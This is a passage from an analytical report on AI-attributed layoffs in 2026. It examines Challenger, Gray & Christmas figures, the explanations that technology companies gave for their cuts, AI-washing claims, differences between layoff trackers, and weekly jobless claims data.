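The same arithmetic applies to November. Here is what the AI share would have been without Procter & Gamble's plan, or if Challenger had recorded the plan under another reason, assuming in each case that it originally counted as AI:

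| Assumed size of the plan | AI share as published | Without the plan | Plan under another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 28% | 20% | 19% |
| 14,000 | 28% | 11% | 9% |

So the most dramatic part of AI's return in November may result from one company's announcement and the decision about how to classify it.

November's cuts were also concentrated in a few states. Ohio, Missouri and Illinois together had 33,312 cuts, or 44% of the national total, up from 3,543 a year earlier. Allstate is based in Illinois, which probably explains part of that state's increase. Missouri went from 105 cuts to 10,362.

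Large layoff plans attributed to other reasons lower AI's share of cuts. That share was 7% in both January and August, although January had more than twice as many AI-attributed cuts, because employers also announced about 100,000 cuts for other reasons in January. For following AI in these reports, the number of cuts is therefore a better starting point than the percentage.

### Trend or peak

May has had the most AI-attributed cuts of any month in 2026 so far. The monthly count rose for three months up to May, then fell in four of the next five. March through July account for 71% of the year's AI-attributed cuts, and August through October for 6%.

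The increase from 2025 is large, however, and doesn't depend on one or two spikes. The median month of 2026 was July, with 10,970 AI-attributed cuts. The median for 2025 was about 110 at most, because employers hardly cited AI in seven of the twelve months. Even October 2026, the month with the fewest that year, had more AI-attributed cuts than the first half of 2025 and December 2025 combined.

Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, 160% more than the 54,694 in the same months of 2025, but all of that growth came in the first five months. From June to November, they attributed 54,679 cuts to AI, about the same as in 2025, when the number was between 54,619 and 54,694. AI's share of all cuts in those six months rose from 12% to 19%, but only because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons.

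Technology followed a similar pattern. At the end of May, its year-to-date cuts were 66% higher than at the same point in 2025, but by the end of November they were 16% higher. From June to November, technology companies announced 30% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025.

Single months are an even less reliable guide. AI-attributed cuts were down 96% from a year earlier in October 2026, but in November they were more than three times as high as a year earlier. Both comparisons depend heavily on the spike of October 2025 and the drop that followed. The figures also can't yet be adjusted for the time of year, because that takes several years of comparable data and the monthly AI count was usually close to zero before July 2025.

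Using the series for forecasting would also be risky. In late 2025, The Spokesman-Review quoted labor market watchers who called the whole Challenger count a "poor predictor of future labor market conditions", and the AI series is a smaller and more volatile part of that count. The months after October 2025 looked like the end of a spike, but a bigger one followed, and the same could happen after May 2026.

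AI had probably also lost its place as the year's most cited reason by the end of November. At the end of August, it led Market and Economic Conditions by 116,175 cuts to 105,335. AI could have stayed ahead through November only if Market and Economic Conditions had accounted for fewer than 11,951 cuts in September and October combined, or under 14% of all cuts in those two months. Market and Economic Conditions was the most cited reason in both months, and its share was at least 17% in every month from May to August.

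Cuts for other reasons fell as AI-attributed cuts rose. Outside Government, employers announced 507,685 cuts from January to August 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier. AI-attributed cuts rose from about 10,400 in the first eight months of 2025 to 116,175 in the same months of 2026. If no government agency cited AI, private-sector cuts for all other reasons fell by a third, from about 587,000 to 391,510.

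Retail accounts for roughly 70,000 of that 195,000 drop, after unusually heavy cuts in 2025. The rest could mean that companies had fewer other reasons to cut jobs, or that they now attribute some cuts to AI that they would once have called restructuring or cost-cutting. Andy Challenger's comments in July give some support to the second explanation. He said that naming AI "can win over investors" and that companies' messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it".

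## What the companies said about AI and their layoffs

The May report doesn't name the companies behind its figures, but many employers published their messages to staff, and some other messages leaked. Meta, Cisco, Intuit, Cloudflare, LinkedIn and Coinbase were among the best-known technology companies to cut jobs that month. Four of them linked the cuts to AI, each in a different way. Intuit said its cuts were "not about AI", and LinkedIn said AI wasn't replacing the people it let go.

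| Company | Date in 2026 | Positions | Share of staff | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Announced 23 April, carried out 20 May | about 8,000 | 10% | Offsetting other investments, mainly in AI |
| Cisco | 13 May | fewer than 4,000 | under 5% | Moving resources to AI and related products |
| Intuit | 20 May | about 3,000 | 17% | Simpler structure, "not about AI" |
| Cloudflare | May | more than 1,100 | about 20% | Staff now use AI throughout the company |
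| LinkedIn | 13 May | about 875 | 5% | Profitability and investment in infrastructure |
| Coinbase | 5 May | about 700 | 14% | Weak crypto market, and AI making small teams faster |

The numbers are worldwide, and it is unclear how many of the positions were in the United States.

### What "because of AI" meant

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, came closest to saying that AI already does the work. In *Building for the future*, its founders, Prince and Zatlyn, told staff that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months. They said employees in engineering, human resources, finance and marketing were running thousands of sessions a day with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. According to NDTV, Prince, the chief executive, wrote in a newspaper op-ed that Cloudflare no longer needed operations experts, middle managers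 or parts of its finance, auditing, legal and compliance teams.

The 600% figure measures how much employees use AI, not how much of their work it can do without them. Cloudflare sells AI tools and calls itself its own "most demanding customer", so its account of the layoffs also advertises its products.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, based its explanation more on what it expected AI to do. Armstrong (2026), in *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%*, said that engineers were finishing in days what used to take a team weeks, and that many workflows "are being automated". But the company was "adjusting early". It still planned to experiment with "one person teams" combining the jobs of engineer, designer and product manager, so it couldn't yet know how many people it would need.

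Meta cut jobs partly to help pay for AI. Its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff on 23 April that the layoffs would make the company more efficient and "offset the other investments we're making", according to NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified those investments as heavy spending on AI. *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Meta expected capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025.

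The layoffs can cover only a small part of the increase in Meta's capital spending, which was due to rise by at least $53 billion. Assuming each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $500,000 a year, the company would save $4 billion a year. Including the 6,000 vacancies that Meta decided not to fill would raise the saving to $7 billion.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was reorganising around products in demand because of the AI boom. CFO Dive (2026) reported that it had taken $1.9 billion of AI infrastructure orders from the largest cloud companies in one quarter and expected about $9 billion for its fiscal year. CRN's *Cisco To Cut Nearly 4,000 Jobs In Restructuring Push Around AI, Security* reported that chief executive Chuck Robbins told analysts the plan would "reallocate resources" to silicon, optics, security and AI. On this account, Cisco cut jobs to spend the money on other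 products, whether or not software could do the employees' work.

In Cisco's published memo, Robbins also listed "our employees' use of AI" as an area for investment. NDTV, citing Forbes, reported this as an admission that the layoffs "were due to AI adoption", but Robbins didn't write that AI had made the departing employees unnecessary.

Challenger could have counted all four explanations under its single AI heading. The firm later recorded Visa's cuts there because Visa expected AI to reshape work. Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger, commenting in May on the April figures, described technology companies as "often citing AI spend and innovation". The firm could also have put Cloudflare and Cisco under Restructuring, Meta under Cost-Cutting and Coinbase under Market and Economic Conditions. The published tables don't show which headings it chose.

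The meanings can also overlap within one company. On 18 May, Gale told Meta's staff that 7,000 employees would move to new groups working on AI products such as agents and apps. She believed the new structure, which would be "flatter" with "smaller teams", would make Meta more productive, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). She also wrote that many managers had used "AI native design principles" when they reorganised their departments, as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. Within a month, Meta had linked its restructuring to the cost of AI, to new AI products and to the productivity it expected from smaller teams.

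### Intuit and LinkedIn

In a 20 May memo, *Architecting Intuit for a new chapter of growth*, Intuit's chief executive, Goodarzi (2026), attributed the cuts to too many layers of management and too many jobs spent on coordination. Roles also overlapped between the company's tax program TurboTax and its personal finance service Credit Karma. The company was also closing two offices and investing less in Mailchimp, its email marketing service.

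When an analyst asked about AI on that day's earnings call, Goodarzi and the chief financial officer, Sandeep Aujla, said the decision was "not about AI", according to CFO Dive (2026). Several outlets still linked the layoffs to AI. HRD's *AI-driven tech job cuts hit two-year high, leaving HR leaders to adapt* (2026) listed Intuit's 3,000 cuts among the month's "AI-related reductions". SiliconANGLE's *Intuit cuts 17% of its staff to focus on AI* (2026) was more careful. It reported that Intuit would put more resources into AI, but that the company insisted it was not replacing anyone through automation.

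The layoffs may not have been completely separate from AI. Goodarzi's memo put an "AI-native platform" first among the company's three priorities, and Aujla agreed that the cuts were about continuing to invest in them. But Aujla also said that most of the savings would go to profit.

In 2024, by contrast, Intuit cut about 1,800 jobs as part of a shift to AI, and its chief executive, Goodarzi, wrote that the company did not "do layoffs to cut costs", according to HRD's *Intuit slashes staff, signs deals with Anthropic and Open AI* (2026). His denial that AI explains the next round of layoffs is fairly credible, because he had already used that explanation once and could easily have reused it.

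LinkedIn's denial was narrower. The Microsoft-owned network cut about 5% of its staff although quarterly revenue had risen 12%, according to Reuters' *LinkedIn planning to lay off 5% of staff in latest tech-sector cuts* (2026). Chief executive Daniel Shapero did not mention AI in his layoff memo, which IBTimes UK published in full as *Read LinkedIn CEO's Internal Memo Announcing Layoffs*. He wrote that LinkedIn had to become more profitable and shift investment "toward areas such as infrastructure".

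A LinkedIn spokesperson called the cuts part of "regular business planning", according to TechRepublic's *LinkedIn Cuts Jobs Despite Revenue Growth as Tech Layoffs Keep Spreading*. Company representatives also said the cuts had nothing to do with AI replacing roles, according to Business Chief's *LinkedIn’s CEO Announces Layoffs Despite Growth in Revenue*.

It is unclear whether LinkedIn cut jobs to help pay for AI. Like Meta, it explained the cuts as a way to spend less on staff and more on other investments. IBTimes UK reported that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was planning $190 billion of capital spending, much of it on AI infrastructure. If Shapero had written "AI infrastructure" instead of "infrastructure", Challenger would have had grounds to record the cuts under AI.

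If Challenger accepted both companies' explanations, Intuit and LinkedIn account for up to 3,875 of the Technology cuts that it did not attribute to AI. That is more than the minimum of 2,529 such cuts implied by the FinTech figures.

### The month in which Challenger counted Meta

Meta's layoffs were the largest of the six. Challenger counts cuts in the month they are announced, so these belong to April. Meta announced the plan on 23 April, giving the number of jobs and the date of the layoffs. *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported on 20 May that the company had notified the affected employees. Much of the coverage treated the cuts as part of the May total. HRD listed Meta among the companies that announced cuts in May, and NDTV named it in an article on the May figures.

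Gale told staff in April that Meta was confirming the plan early because the press had already reported details of it, according to Quartz (2026).

April's Technology total of 33,361 is large enough to include Meta's cuts. Microsoft had offered voluntary retirement to about 8,750 US employees, The American Bazaar (2026) reported, and Challenger probably counted all of them. It recorded 9,295 cuts under Voluntary Severance/Buyouts in April, up from 361 in the first three months of the year. Microsoft and Meta together would make up half of the Technology total.

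California's figures suggest that Meta's 8,000 cuts were counted in May instead. Employers there announced 35,101 cuts that month, compared with an average of about 10,500 a month from January to April. Cisco, Intuit, Cloudflare and LinkedIn, which all have their headquarters in the state, account for about 9,000 at most. Adding Meta's cuts would help explain the increase, but other Californian companies could also have caused it, so the month remains uncertain.

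The reason Challenger gave for Meta's 8,000 cuts could also depend on the month in which it counted them. Its April total for Cost-Cutting was 12,912, large enough to include them. The May total was only 3,765, so if Challenger counted all of Meta's cuts in May, it must have listed at least some of them under another reason, most likely AI.

The month makes a large difference to the May headlines. Suppose Challenger counted Meta's 8,000 cuts in May and attributed them to AI. Moving them to April would change the figures as follows:

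| | April as published | May as published | April with Meta | May without Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 83,387 | 97,006 | 91,387 | 89,006 |
| Technology cuts | 33,361 | 38,242 | 41,361 | 30,242 |
| AI-attributed cuts | 21,490 | 38,579 | 29,490 | 30,579 |

May would then have had fewer cuts than April and fewer than May 2025 (93,816), so it would no longer be the highest May since 2020. Technology cuts would have peaked in April, above their August 2024 level. AI would still have been the most cited reason in May, and the monthly AI record would still stand, but AI-attributed cuts would have risen by about 1,100 from April instead of 17,089. If Challenger already counted Meta's cuts in April, the published May figures include none of them and need no adjustment.

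### How much of the Technology total the named companies explain

Challenger, Gray & Christmas probably counted Coinbase under FinTech rather than Technology. Coinbase's 700 cuts and the roughly 4,760 in a multi-year plan at the payments company PayPal add up to about 5,460, close to the 5,731 FinTech cuts that Challenger recorded for May. Adding Intuit's 3,000 would exceed that total. Intuit would also make up more than half of the FinTech cuts, which fits badly with Challenger's remark that the bulk of them cited AI, so Intuit is more likely to be in Technology.

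That leaves Cisco, Intuit, Cloudflare and LinkedIn of the six companies, plus Meta if Challenger counted its cuts in May. In two smaller cases, HRD reports 400 cuts at the online marketplace Groupon, and Business Today's *May Mayhem 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,000 at the website builder Wix.

| | Cuts | Share of Technology total |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 4,000 | 10% |
| Intuit | 3,000 | 8% |
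| Cloudflare | 1,100 | 3% |
| Wix | 1,000 | 3% |
| LinkedIn | 875 | 2% |
| Groupon | 400 | 1% |
| Total without Meta | 10,375 | 27% |
| Total with Meta | 18,375 | 48% |
| Technology total | 38,242 | 100% |

If Meta was in the May count, 19,867 cuts remain unexplained; if it wasn't, 27,867 do. The real number is probably larger because the companies' figures are worldwide, Wix is an Israeli company, and Challenger may have put Groupon under Retail.

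Business Today also lists layoffs at Upwork, ZoomInfo, Bill.com and Arctic Wolf but gives no numbers. To fill even the smaller gap, about 40 companies would have to cut 500 jobs each, or there would have to be a few large layoff plans that got much less attention than Meta's.

The AI total is equally hard to trace. Meta, Cisco, Cloudflare and Coinbase together announced about 13,800 cuts, equal to 36% of the record 38,579 that Challenger attributed to AI in May. Even if Challenger counted all of those cuts under AI, nearly two-thirds of the total came from other employers, whose explanations may have been stronger or weaker than those four companies' explanations.

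### The charge of AI-washing

AI-washing means blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) accused companies of this the day after Coinbase's announcement, arguing that the evidence pointed to "a messier mix of automation, cost-cutting and market pressure". The article also cites a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who might be expected to welcome claims about how much AI can do.

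The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that "essentially, every large company is overstaffed" and that they all now had "the silver bullet excuse" of AI. He thought many were overstaffed by 75%.

Weak demand is the easiest motive to check, and among these six companies it fits only Coinbase. Armstrong cited the "down market" in cryptocurrency before he mentioned AI, and said that costs had to come down. The Block's *Coinbase cuts 14% of staff as it navigates downturn* (2026) also put the downturn first. Recording these cuts under AI alone would leave out half of Armstrong's explanation.

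The other companies were growing. The latest quarterly revenue was up 33% at Meta, 12% at Cisco and LinkedIn, and 10% at Intuit, and Cloudflare was growing by more than 30% a year. These companies weren't reacting to falling sales, though they may have feared weaker demand later.

Over-hiring is a more plausible explanation for the layoffs. Fortune described technology companies as still cutting bureaucracy left over from the hiring boom at the end of the pandemic, and TechSpot (2026) reported that industry insiders considered over-hiring a significant factor alongside AI.

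In their layoff memos, Intuit, Coinbase and Meta all said they wanted fewer layers of management. Coinbase limited itself to five layers below its top executives and gave some managers 15 or more direct reports. Coinbase and Meta linked the new structure to AI, while Intuit described much the same change as ordinary simplification. Companies were flattening their management long before they had AI agents, so a flatter structure is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts.

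Citing AI can also spare executives from admitting a mistake. When Meta laid off 11,000 people in 2022, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told them, "I got this wrong". In May 2026 he wrote instead that AI was the most consequential technology of our lifetimes and that "success isn't a given", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Citing AI could also draw attention away from Meta's other troubles. Ruwitch mentions its retreat from virtual reality and two court defeats over harm to children and young people.

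The evidence is mixed for the claim that companies wanted to please investors. Cisco's shares rose about 20% in after-hours trading, and KTVU's *Cisco to cut thousands of jobs* (2026) attributed the rise to the layoffs. But Cisco announced record revenue and large AI orders at the same time, which could explain the rise without the job cuts.

Of the six companies, Cloudflare gave the most direct AI explanation for its layoffs. Its shares fell almost 19% after the announcement, although its results had beaten expectations, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era*. Its executives may still have hoped to impress investors by mentioning AI, but doing so didn't guarantee a higher share price.

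### The case that the changes are real

When Fortune asked Cloudflare for comment, the company pointed to Prince's op-ed and the email to staff, where Prince and Zatlyn had written that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting exercise". The severance terms fit that claim for 2026, because Cloudflare promised departing employees the equivalent of their full base pay until the end of the year. But the company will save their salaries from 2027.

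Cisco's chief financial officer, Mark Patterson, similarly said that "this was really not a savings-driven restructure", according to CFO Dive. Cisco expected charges of up to $1 billion for fewer than 4,000 positions, or roughly $250,000 each. That is expensive for a company that only wants to cut costs quickly, but the charge is one-off, while the salary savings continue. Cisco's order book is stronger support for Patterson's claim, because it gave the company an obvious reason to move money into AI equipment.

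The evidence of a real reorganisation is strongest at Meta. Moving 7,000 other employees into AI work and roughly doubling capital spending would be unnecessary if the company needed AI only as an excuse for layoffs. In June, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta had "made mistakes and will almost certainly make more" in the restructuring, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta ‘Made Mistakes’* (Small, 2026).

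These replies are convincing evidence that AI played some part in the layoffs, but much weaker evidence that it had taken over the work. Meta and Cisco can both show that they were moving money and people towards AI, which they could have done even if AI had not yet replaced a single employee. Cloudflare and Coinbase claimed that AI was changing how much work their staff could do, but they supported this with usage figures and anecdotes. Neither memo compares a team's measured output before and after it started using AI.

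Zuckerberg said on 20 May that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs that year, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026). Prince and Zatlyn wrote that they didn't want to repeat theirs "for the foreseeable future". If AI were steadily taking over jobs at these companies, one would expect further cuts as it improved. But executives have good reason to reassure the people who remain, and a company can also shrink by hiring fewer people, which a count of announced job cuts would miss. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* thought that weaker hiring, especially for junior roles, might be the larger effect of AI.

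## Why Layoffs.fyi counted fewer tech layoffs

Layoffs.fyi, a website that lists layoffs at technology companies worldwide, counted 28,889 for May 2026, according to IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026). Challenger's Technology total was a third higher, although Challenger covers only US-based employers.

| | Layoffs.fyi | Challenger, Technology |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10,577 | 10,598 |
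| March 2026 | over 46,000 | 18,720 |
| May 2026 | 28,889 | 38,242 |
| Year to date, end of May 2026 | 116,739 | 123,653 |

The two counts differed by 21 in May 2025, and their totals for the first five months of 2026 differ by 6%. Both show a steep rise from May 2025 to May 2026. They differ mostly in individual months, and most of all in March, when Layoffs.fyi recorded its highest monthly count of the year so far.

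### How the site works

Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, started Layoffs.fyi in March 2020 to help people laid off in the pandemic find new jobs. According to the site, Lee lists layoffs that the media have reported, the company has announced or someone has otherwise verified. He leaves out rumours and links each entry to a source. The site describes its figures as "likely an undercount". Visitors to its *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* can report missing layoffs.

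Layoffs.fyi doesn't define "tech company". In 2022 it covered startups and tech companies that had recently gone public, according to Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022), but it now includes the industry's largest employers. Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026) cites the site's total of 123,305 layoffs as of 2 September. Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta accounted for almost half of them. The list also included the electric-car maker Lucid Motors, the Indian food-delivery company Zomato and the Swedish telecoms supplier Ericsson.

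Each layoff on the site has a date, but the site doesn't explain whether that is the day of the announcement or the day people leave. Lee probably counted Meta's layoffs in May, when they were carried out, rather than in April, when Meta announced them. Business Today named Meta first among the companies behind the site's May figure of 28,889. PayPal, Cisco, Intuit, Cloudflare, Wix, LinkedIn and Coinbase account for about 15,400 of those layoffs. Without Meta, the other 13,500 or so would have to come from companies that got less attention, and that is more than the site's total for all of May 2025. This one case doesn't establish how Lee dated other companies' layoffs.

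Layoffs.fyi's employee totals seem to leave out layoffs of unknown size. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gave the site's total for 2025 as 122,549 employees at 257 companies. By September 2026, the total for 2025 was 122,606 employees at 278 companies. It had gained 21 companies but only 57 employees, so most of the new entries probably had no headcount, unless Lee also corrected other entries downwards.

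Keenable's *Layoffs.fyi now counts 115,430 tech workers cut across 152 companies* (2026), a machine-made extract from Layoffs.fyi, lists only a percentage or no figure for 46 of 143 layoffs. The extract is a rough guide at best, since its headline total is almost 8,000 lower than the one Free Press Journal reported for the same day.

Lee also keeps a list of layoffs linked to AI, *AI Layoffs Tracker*, which uses a broader test than Challenger's. It includes every layoff that "the company or press attributed to AI", whether to pay for AI, to replace people with it or to respond to competition from it. Intuit's May layoffs could qualify on press coverage alone, despite the company's denial.

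### How a worldwide count came out below a US one

Different definitions of the sector make the gap harder to explain. Layoffs.fyi includes PayPal and Coinbase, which Challenger probably counted under FinTech. Without those two companies, its May count would be about 23,400, against Challenger's 38,242. Layoffs.fyi also covers foreign companies that Challenger leaves out. Challenger may count some businesses as Technology that Layoffs.fyi would not, such as IT contractors, but neither publishes a definition that would settle this.

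The best-documented explanation is that Layoffs.fyi misses some layoffs, as the site acknowledges. Challenger uses government filings as well as public statements, so it can count cuts that no journalist reported. Layoffs without a headcount also lower the Layoffs.fyi total. But if those layoffs averaged 200 people, about 47 of them in May would be needed to account for the gap of 9,353, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

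Challenger also counts voluntary departures, probably including Microsoft's large retirement offer in April. Layoffs.fyi evidently left that offer out, since Free Press Journal put the site's Microsoft total at roughly 4,800 in September, and the company had announced a round of about that size in July. This difference helps explain why Challenger's count was some 25,000 higher for January, February and April combined. It does little to explain the gap in May, when Challenger recorded only 163 voluntary departures across all sectors.

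Announced cuts can also include vacant jobs, as CME Group notes, and these could matter more in May. Challenger may have counted Meta's 6,000 unfilled vacancies along with Meta's layoffs, though this is a guess. If it did, they would explain almost two-thirds of the May gap. Layoffs.fyi can't have included the vacancies, because its total for Meta in September was only 10,400.

The comparison between a worldwide count and a US one is also misleading, because Challenger seems to include some foreign positions. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) attributes the Technology total for March "primarily" to a workforce reduction in Dell's annual filing. If that means more than half, Dell accounted for at least 9,360 cuts. Keenable gives Dell's reduction as 11,000 positions, or 10% of its workforce. Challenger could have counted only US jobs if at least 85% of those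 positions were in the United States, but that is unlikely for a company with so many employees abroad.

Both counts probably use worldwide figures for at least some large American companies. Layoffs.fyi also includes foreign companies, while Challenger includes buyouts, perhaps vacancies, and more of the layoffs that get little publicity. In May 2026, Challenger's additions were larger. Without a list of the companies Challenger counted, outsiders can't work out how much each addition contributed.

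### Oracle and the March gap

In March, by contrast, Layoffs.fyi counted about 27,300 more tech layoffs than Challenger. Most of the gap comes from the software company Oracle. Dell's job cuts don't explain it, because both counts recorded them in March.

On 31 March, Oracle told employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries by email that it was their last working day, according to The Next Web (2026). Oracle didn't confirm how many people it had dismissed. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated 20,000 to 30,000. The low end of that range would account for 73% of the March gap, and the high end would account for all of it.

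Challenger's March report mentioned Oracle's layoffs but noted that the company "has not released a total figure". Challenger can't have included even TD Cowen's lower estimate, because its Technology total for the month was 18,720 and Dell made up most of that. Layoffs.fyi must have used an estimate, because its March total included more than 35,000 layoffs apart from Dell's, which would be hard to reach without Oracle.

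Challenger may have added Austin-based Oracle's cuts to its count in April. Texas employers announced 19,712 cuts that month, calculated by subtracting Challenger's published totals, compared with 1,560 in January and February combined and 2,015 in May. If Texas would otherwise have had about 2,000 cuts in April, Oracle could account for about 17,700. That would be further evidence that Challenger includes foreign positions, since only 58,000 of Oracle's 162,000 employees were in the US, according to a report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Oracle Laid Off (Tens of?) Thousands of People in March*.

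Challenger's figures show technology cuts rising from 18,720 in March to 33,361 in April and 38,242 in May. That steady rise depends on counting one company's 17,700 cuts in April. If those cuts were counted in March, the technology total would fall from about 36,400 in March to 15,700 in April, then rise to 38,242 in May.

The same subtraction makes it more likely that Challenger counted Meta's cuts in May. California employers announced 8,645 cuts in April, so including Meta's 8,000 would leave 645 for the rest of the state, compared with 6,929 statewide in March. The main doubt is whether Challenger assigned many of Meta's positions to other states. If Challenger did count Meta's cuts in May, their timing doesn't explain the May gap, because both counts included them that month.

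Lee seems to have revised the Oracle figure later. The site's total for the year rose by 6,566 between early June and early September. Microsoft, Zillow and Etsy account for about 5,500 of that, which would leave about 1,000 for all other tech companies worldwide. Challenger counted 31,473 Technology cuts from June to August.

The most likely reason is a large downward correction, probably to the Oracle figure. In June the company disclosed that it had cut 21,000 jobs over the past year, according to *Oracle Laid Off 21,000 Employees Over The Past Year* (2026), a news story reposted on Guthrie County's website. In September, Layoffs.fyi listed close to 21,000 layoffs at Oracle. If Lee had originally listed 30,000, the correction would have lowered the March total to about 37,000. That is twice Challenger's figure and may still be too high, since some of the 21,000 had presumably left before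 March.

### PayPal's plan under each counting rule

On 5 May, PayPal told analysts that it would save at least $1.5 billion over two to three years. Its chief financial officer, Jamie Miller, said the company would "eliminate duplications, and remove layers" and use more AI and automation, according to Placera's *PayPal Targets More Than $1.5 Billion in Cost Cuts*. The changes would run through 2026 and into 2027.

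The number of PayPal job cuts came from press reports. A person familiar with the plan told The Wall Street Journal that PayPal would cut 20% of its staff over two to three years. Oninvest's *PayPal to cut 20% of staff as part of business reorganization* (2026) explained that the widely repeated figure of 4,760 is 20% of the company's 23,800 employees. Crowdfund Insider's *PayPal’s Job Cuts Highlight Fintech’s Cost-Cutting Efforts but Recent Recalls Raise Questions* (2026) gave a looser figure of more than 4,500.

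Some outlets reported the plan as layoffs that had already happened. IANS listed PayPal among companies that "implemented mass layoffs", though it described the timetable correctly further down. Business Today counted the plan twice, writing that PayPal had laid off 4,760 employees and might "further cut about 20%" over the next two to three years. Taken literally, that would total 8,568 jobs.

Here is what different rules would record for May:

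| Rule | PayPal cuts in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole plan in the month of the announcement (Challenger) | 4,760, under FinTech |
| Layoffs reported by the media, but no rumours (Layoffs.fyi) | 4,760, or none on a strict reading |
| Plan spread evenly over two to three years | 132 to 198 |
| People who left in May | Unknown, possibly none |

Judging by its FinTech total, Challenger probably recorded PayPal's whole plan. If so, it accepted a number that PayPal had not announced, although it seems to have left out the estimates for Oracle in March. Challenger may have considered a percentage of a known workforce more reliable than an analyst's range, but the reports don't explain why it treated the two companies differently.

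Layoffs.fyi excludes unverified reports, and the 20% figure for PayPal came from one unnamed person. Lee evidently accepted it anyway, because by September the site listed roughly 4,000 or more layoffs at PayPal. If the site counted all 4,760 in May, a plan that had barely started made up 16% of the month's layoffs.

PayPal could also end up cutting fewer jobs. Shopifreaks' *PayPal plans to cut 20% of its global workforce* (2026) noted that two other payments companies, Klarna and Block, had quietly begun rehiring after their own cuts.

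### TrueUp

TrueUp, a job search platform that also tracks tech layoffs, has higher totals than Layoffs.fyi. By mid-May, it had counted more than 135,700 tech layoffs in 2026, already above Challenger's total through the end of May, according to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026). For 2025, TrueUp counted about 246,000, twice as many as Layoffs.fyi. TrueUp includes people who are only "part of announced cuts", but that alone is unlikely to double a year's total, so it probably also covers more companies.

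TrueUp's timing matches that of Layoffs.fyi. TrueUp counted almost 50,000 layoffs in March, including 30,000 at Oracle, but only about 18,600 in April, when Challenger's Technology total jumped to 33,361.

TrueUp had the same difficulty with dates. In mid-May it counted Meta's announced layoffs in its April figure, but later that month TechSpot, using TrueUp's data, called them the largest of May's layoffs. TechSpot also noted a large block for PayPal in TrueUp's chart and said it was unclear how many of those cuts, if any, would happen in May.

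## Jobless claims, payrolls and the market reaction in the same week

Official statistics come closer than the private counts to showing how many Americans lost their jobs in May. On 4 June, the same day as the Challenger report, the Labor Department reported that weekly jobless claims had risen to their highest level since February. On 5 June it reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, about twice as many as economists had forecast.

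### The claims release of 4 June

Initial claims rose by 13,000 to a seasonally adjusted 225,000 in the week ended 30 May, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026). The four-week average, which smooths out weekly swings, rose by 6,500 to 214,750. Continuing claims, which are reported a week later, fell by 8,000 to 1.777 million.

Economists had expected fewer initial claims. The median forecast in Bloomberg's survey was 215,000 (Saraiva, 2026, *US jobless claims rose in holiday week to most since February*). The forecast in a Reuters survey was 213,000, according to *US weekly jobless claims increase to four-month high; worker productivity revised down*, a Reuters story reprinted in the Miami Herald. The highest forecast in a survey by the data firm Econoday was 225,000, according to CME Group.

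Before seasonal adjustment, claims fell by 121 from the week before, to 187,978. The department had expected seasonal factors to lower them by 10,803, presumably because the week included the Memorial Day holiday. Claims barely changed instead, so the seasonally adjusted figure rose. If they had fallen as expected, it would have stayed at about 212,000.

Economists therefore dismissed the increase, the Miami Herald reported. Nancy Vanden Houten of the consultancy Oxford Economics expected more noise in the following weeks, because some states let school workers claim benefits over the summer and the seasonal model doesn't always account for that. Claims had also stayed between 190,000 and 230,000 all year, below the 244,000 recorded in the same week of 2025.

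Jobless claims rose by 3,930 in California and by 1,702, or 48%, in Tennessee, the two states where Challenger counted the most announced cuts in May. Some of those cuts may already have been producing claims, but one week is weak evidence. The department also warns that each week's first state figures aren't directly comparable with the previous week's, because it first counts claims by the state that pays the benefits and later by where the claimant lives. A week earlier, California had 5,023 fewer claims than in the same week of 2025.

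Few states explain their jobless claims figures. For the week ended 23 May, Missouri and Illinois attributed their increases to layoffs in transportation and warehousing, hotels and restaurants, health care and construction, and neither mentioned technology.

Oliver Allen, senior US economist at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, called the trend in claims "very subdued" but told Reuters it would be unwise to conclude that the labor market was fine. He described the market as "low fire, low hire" and said that only about one in four unemployed people makes a claim. That is roughly consistent with the official rates, which put unemployment at 4.3% and people drawing state benefits at 1.2% of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers. Low claims mean that few people are starting to draw benefits, but they don't measure how long unemployed people take to find work.

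### From an announcement to a claim

An announced job cut adds to initial claims only if someone in the United States loses a job and applies for unemployment benefits. Many announced cuts never lead to a claim, and others take months to do so.

A job cut can lead to a US jobless claim only if the position is in the United States and someone holds it. Challenger's count may include foreign positions and vacancies.

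The employer then has to dismiss the person. If it shrinks through attrition, nobody is laid off. People who accept a buyout or retire early have left voluntarily, which often disqualifies them from unemployment benefits. Few of the Microsoft employees who received a retirement offer in April are likely to have claimed them.

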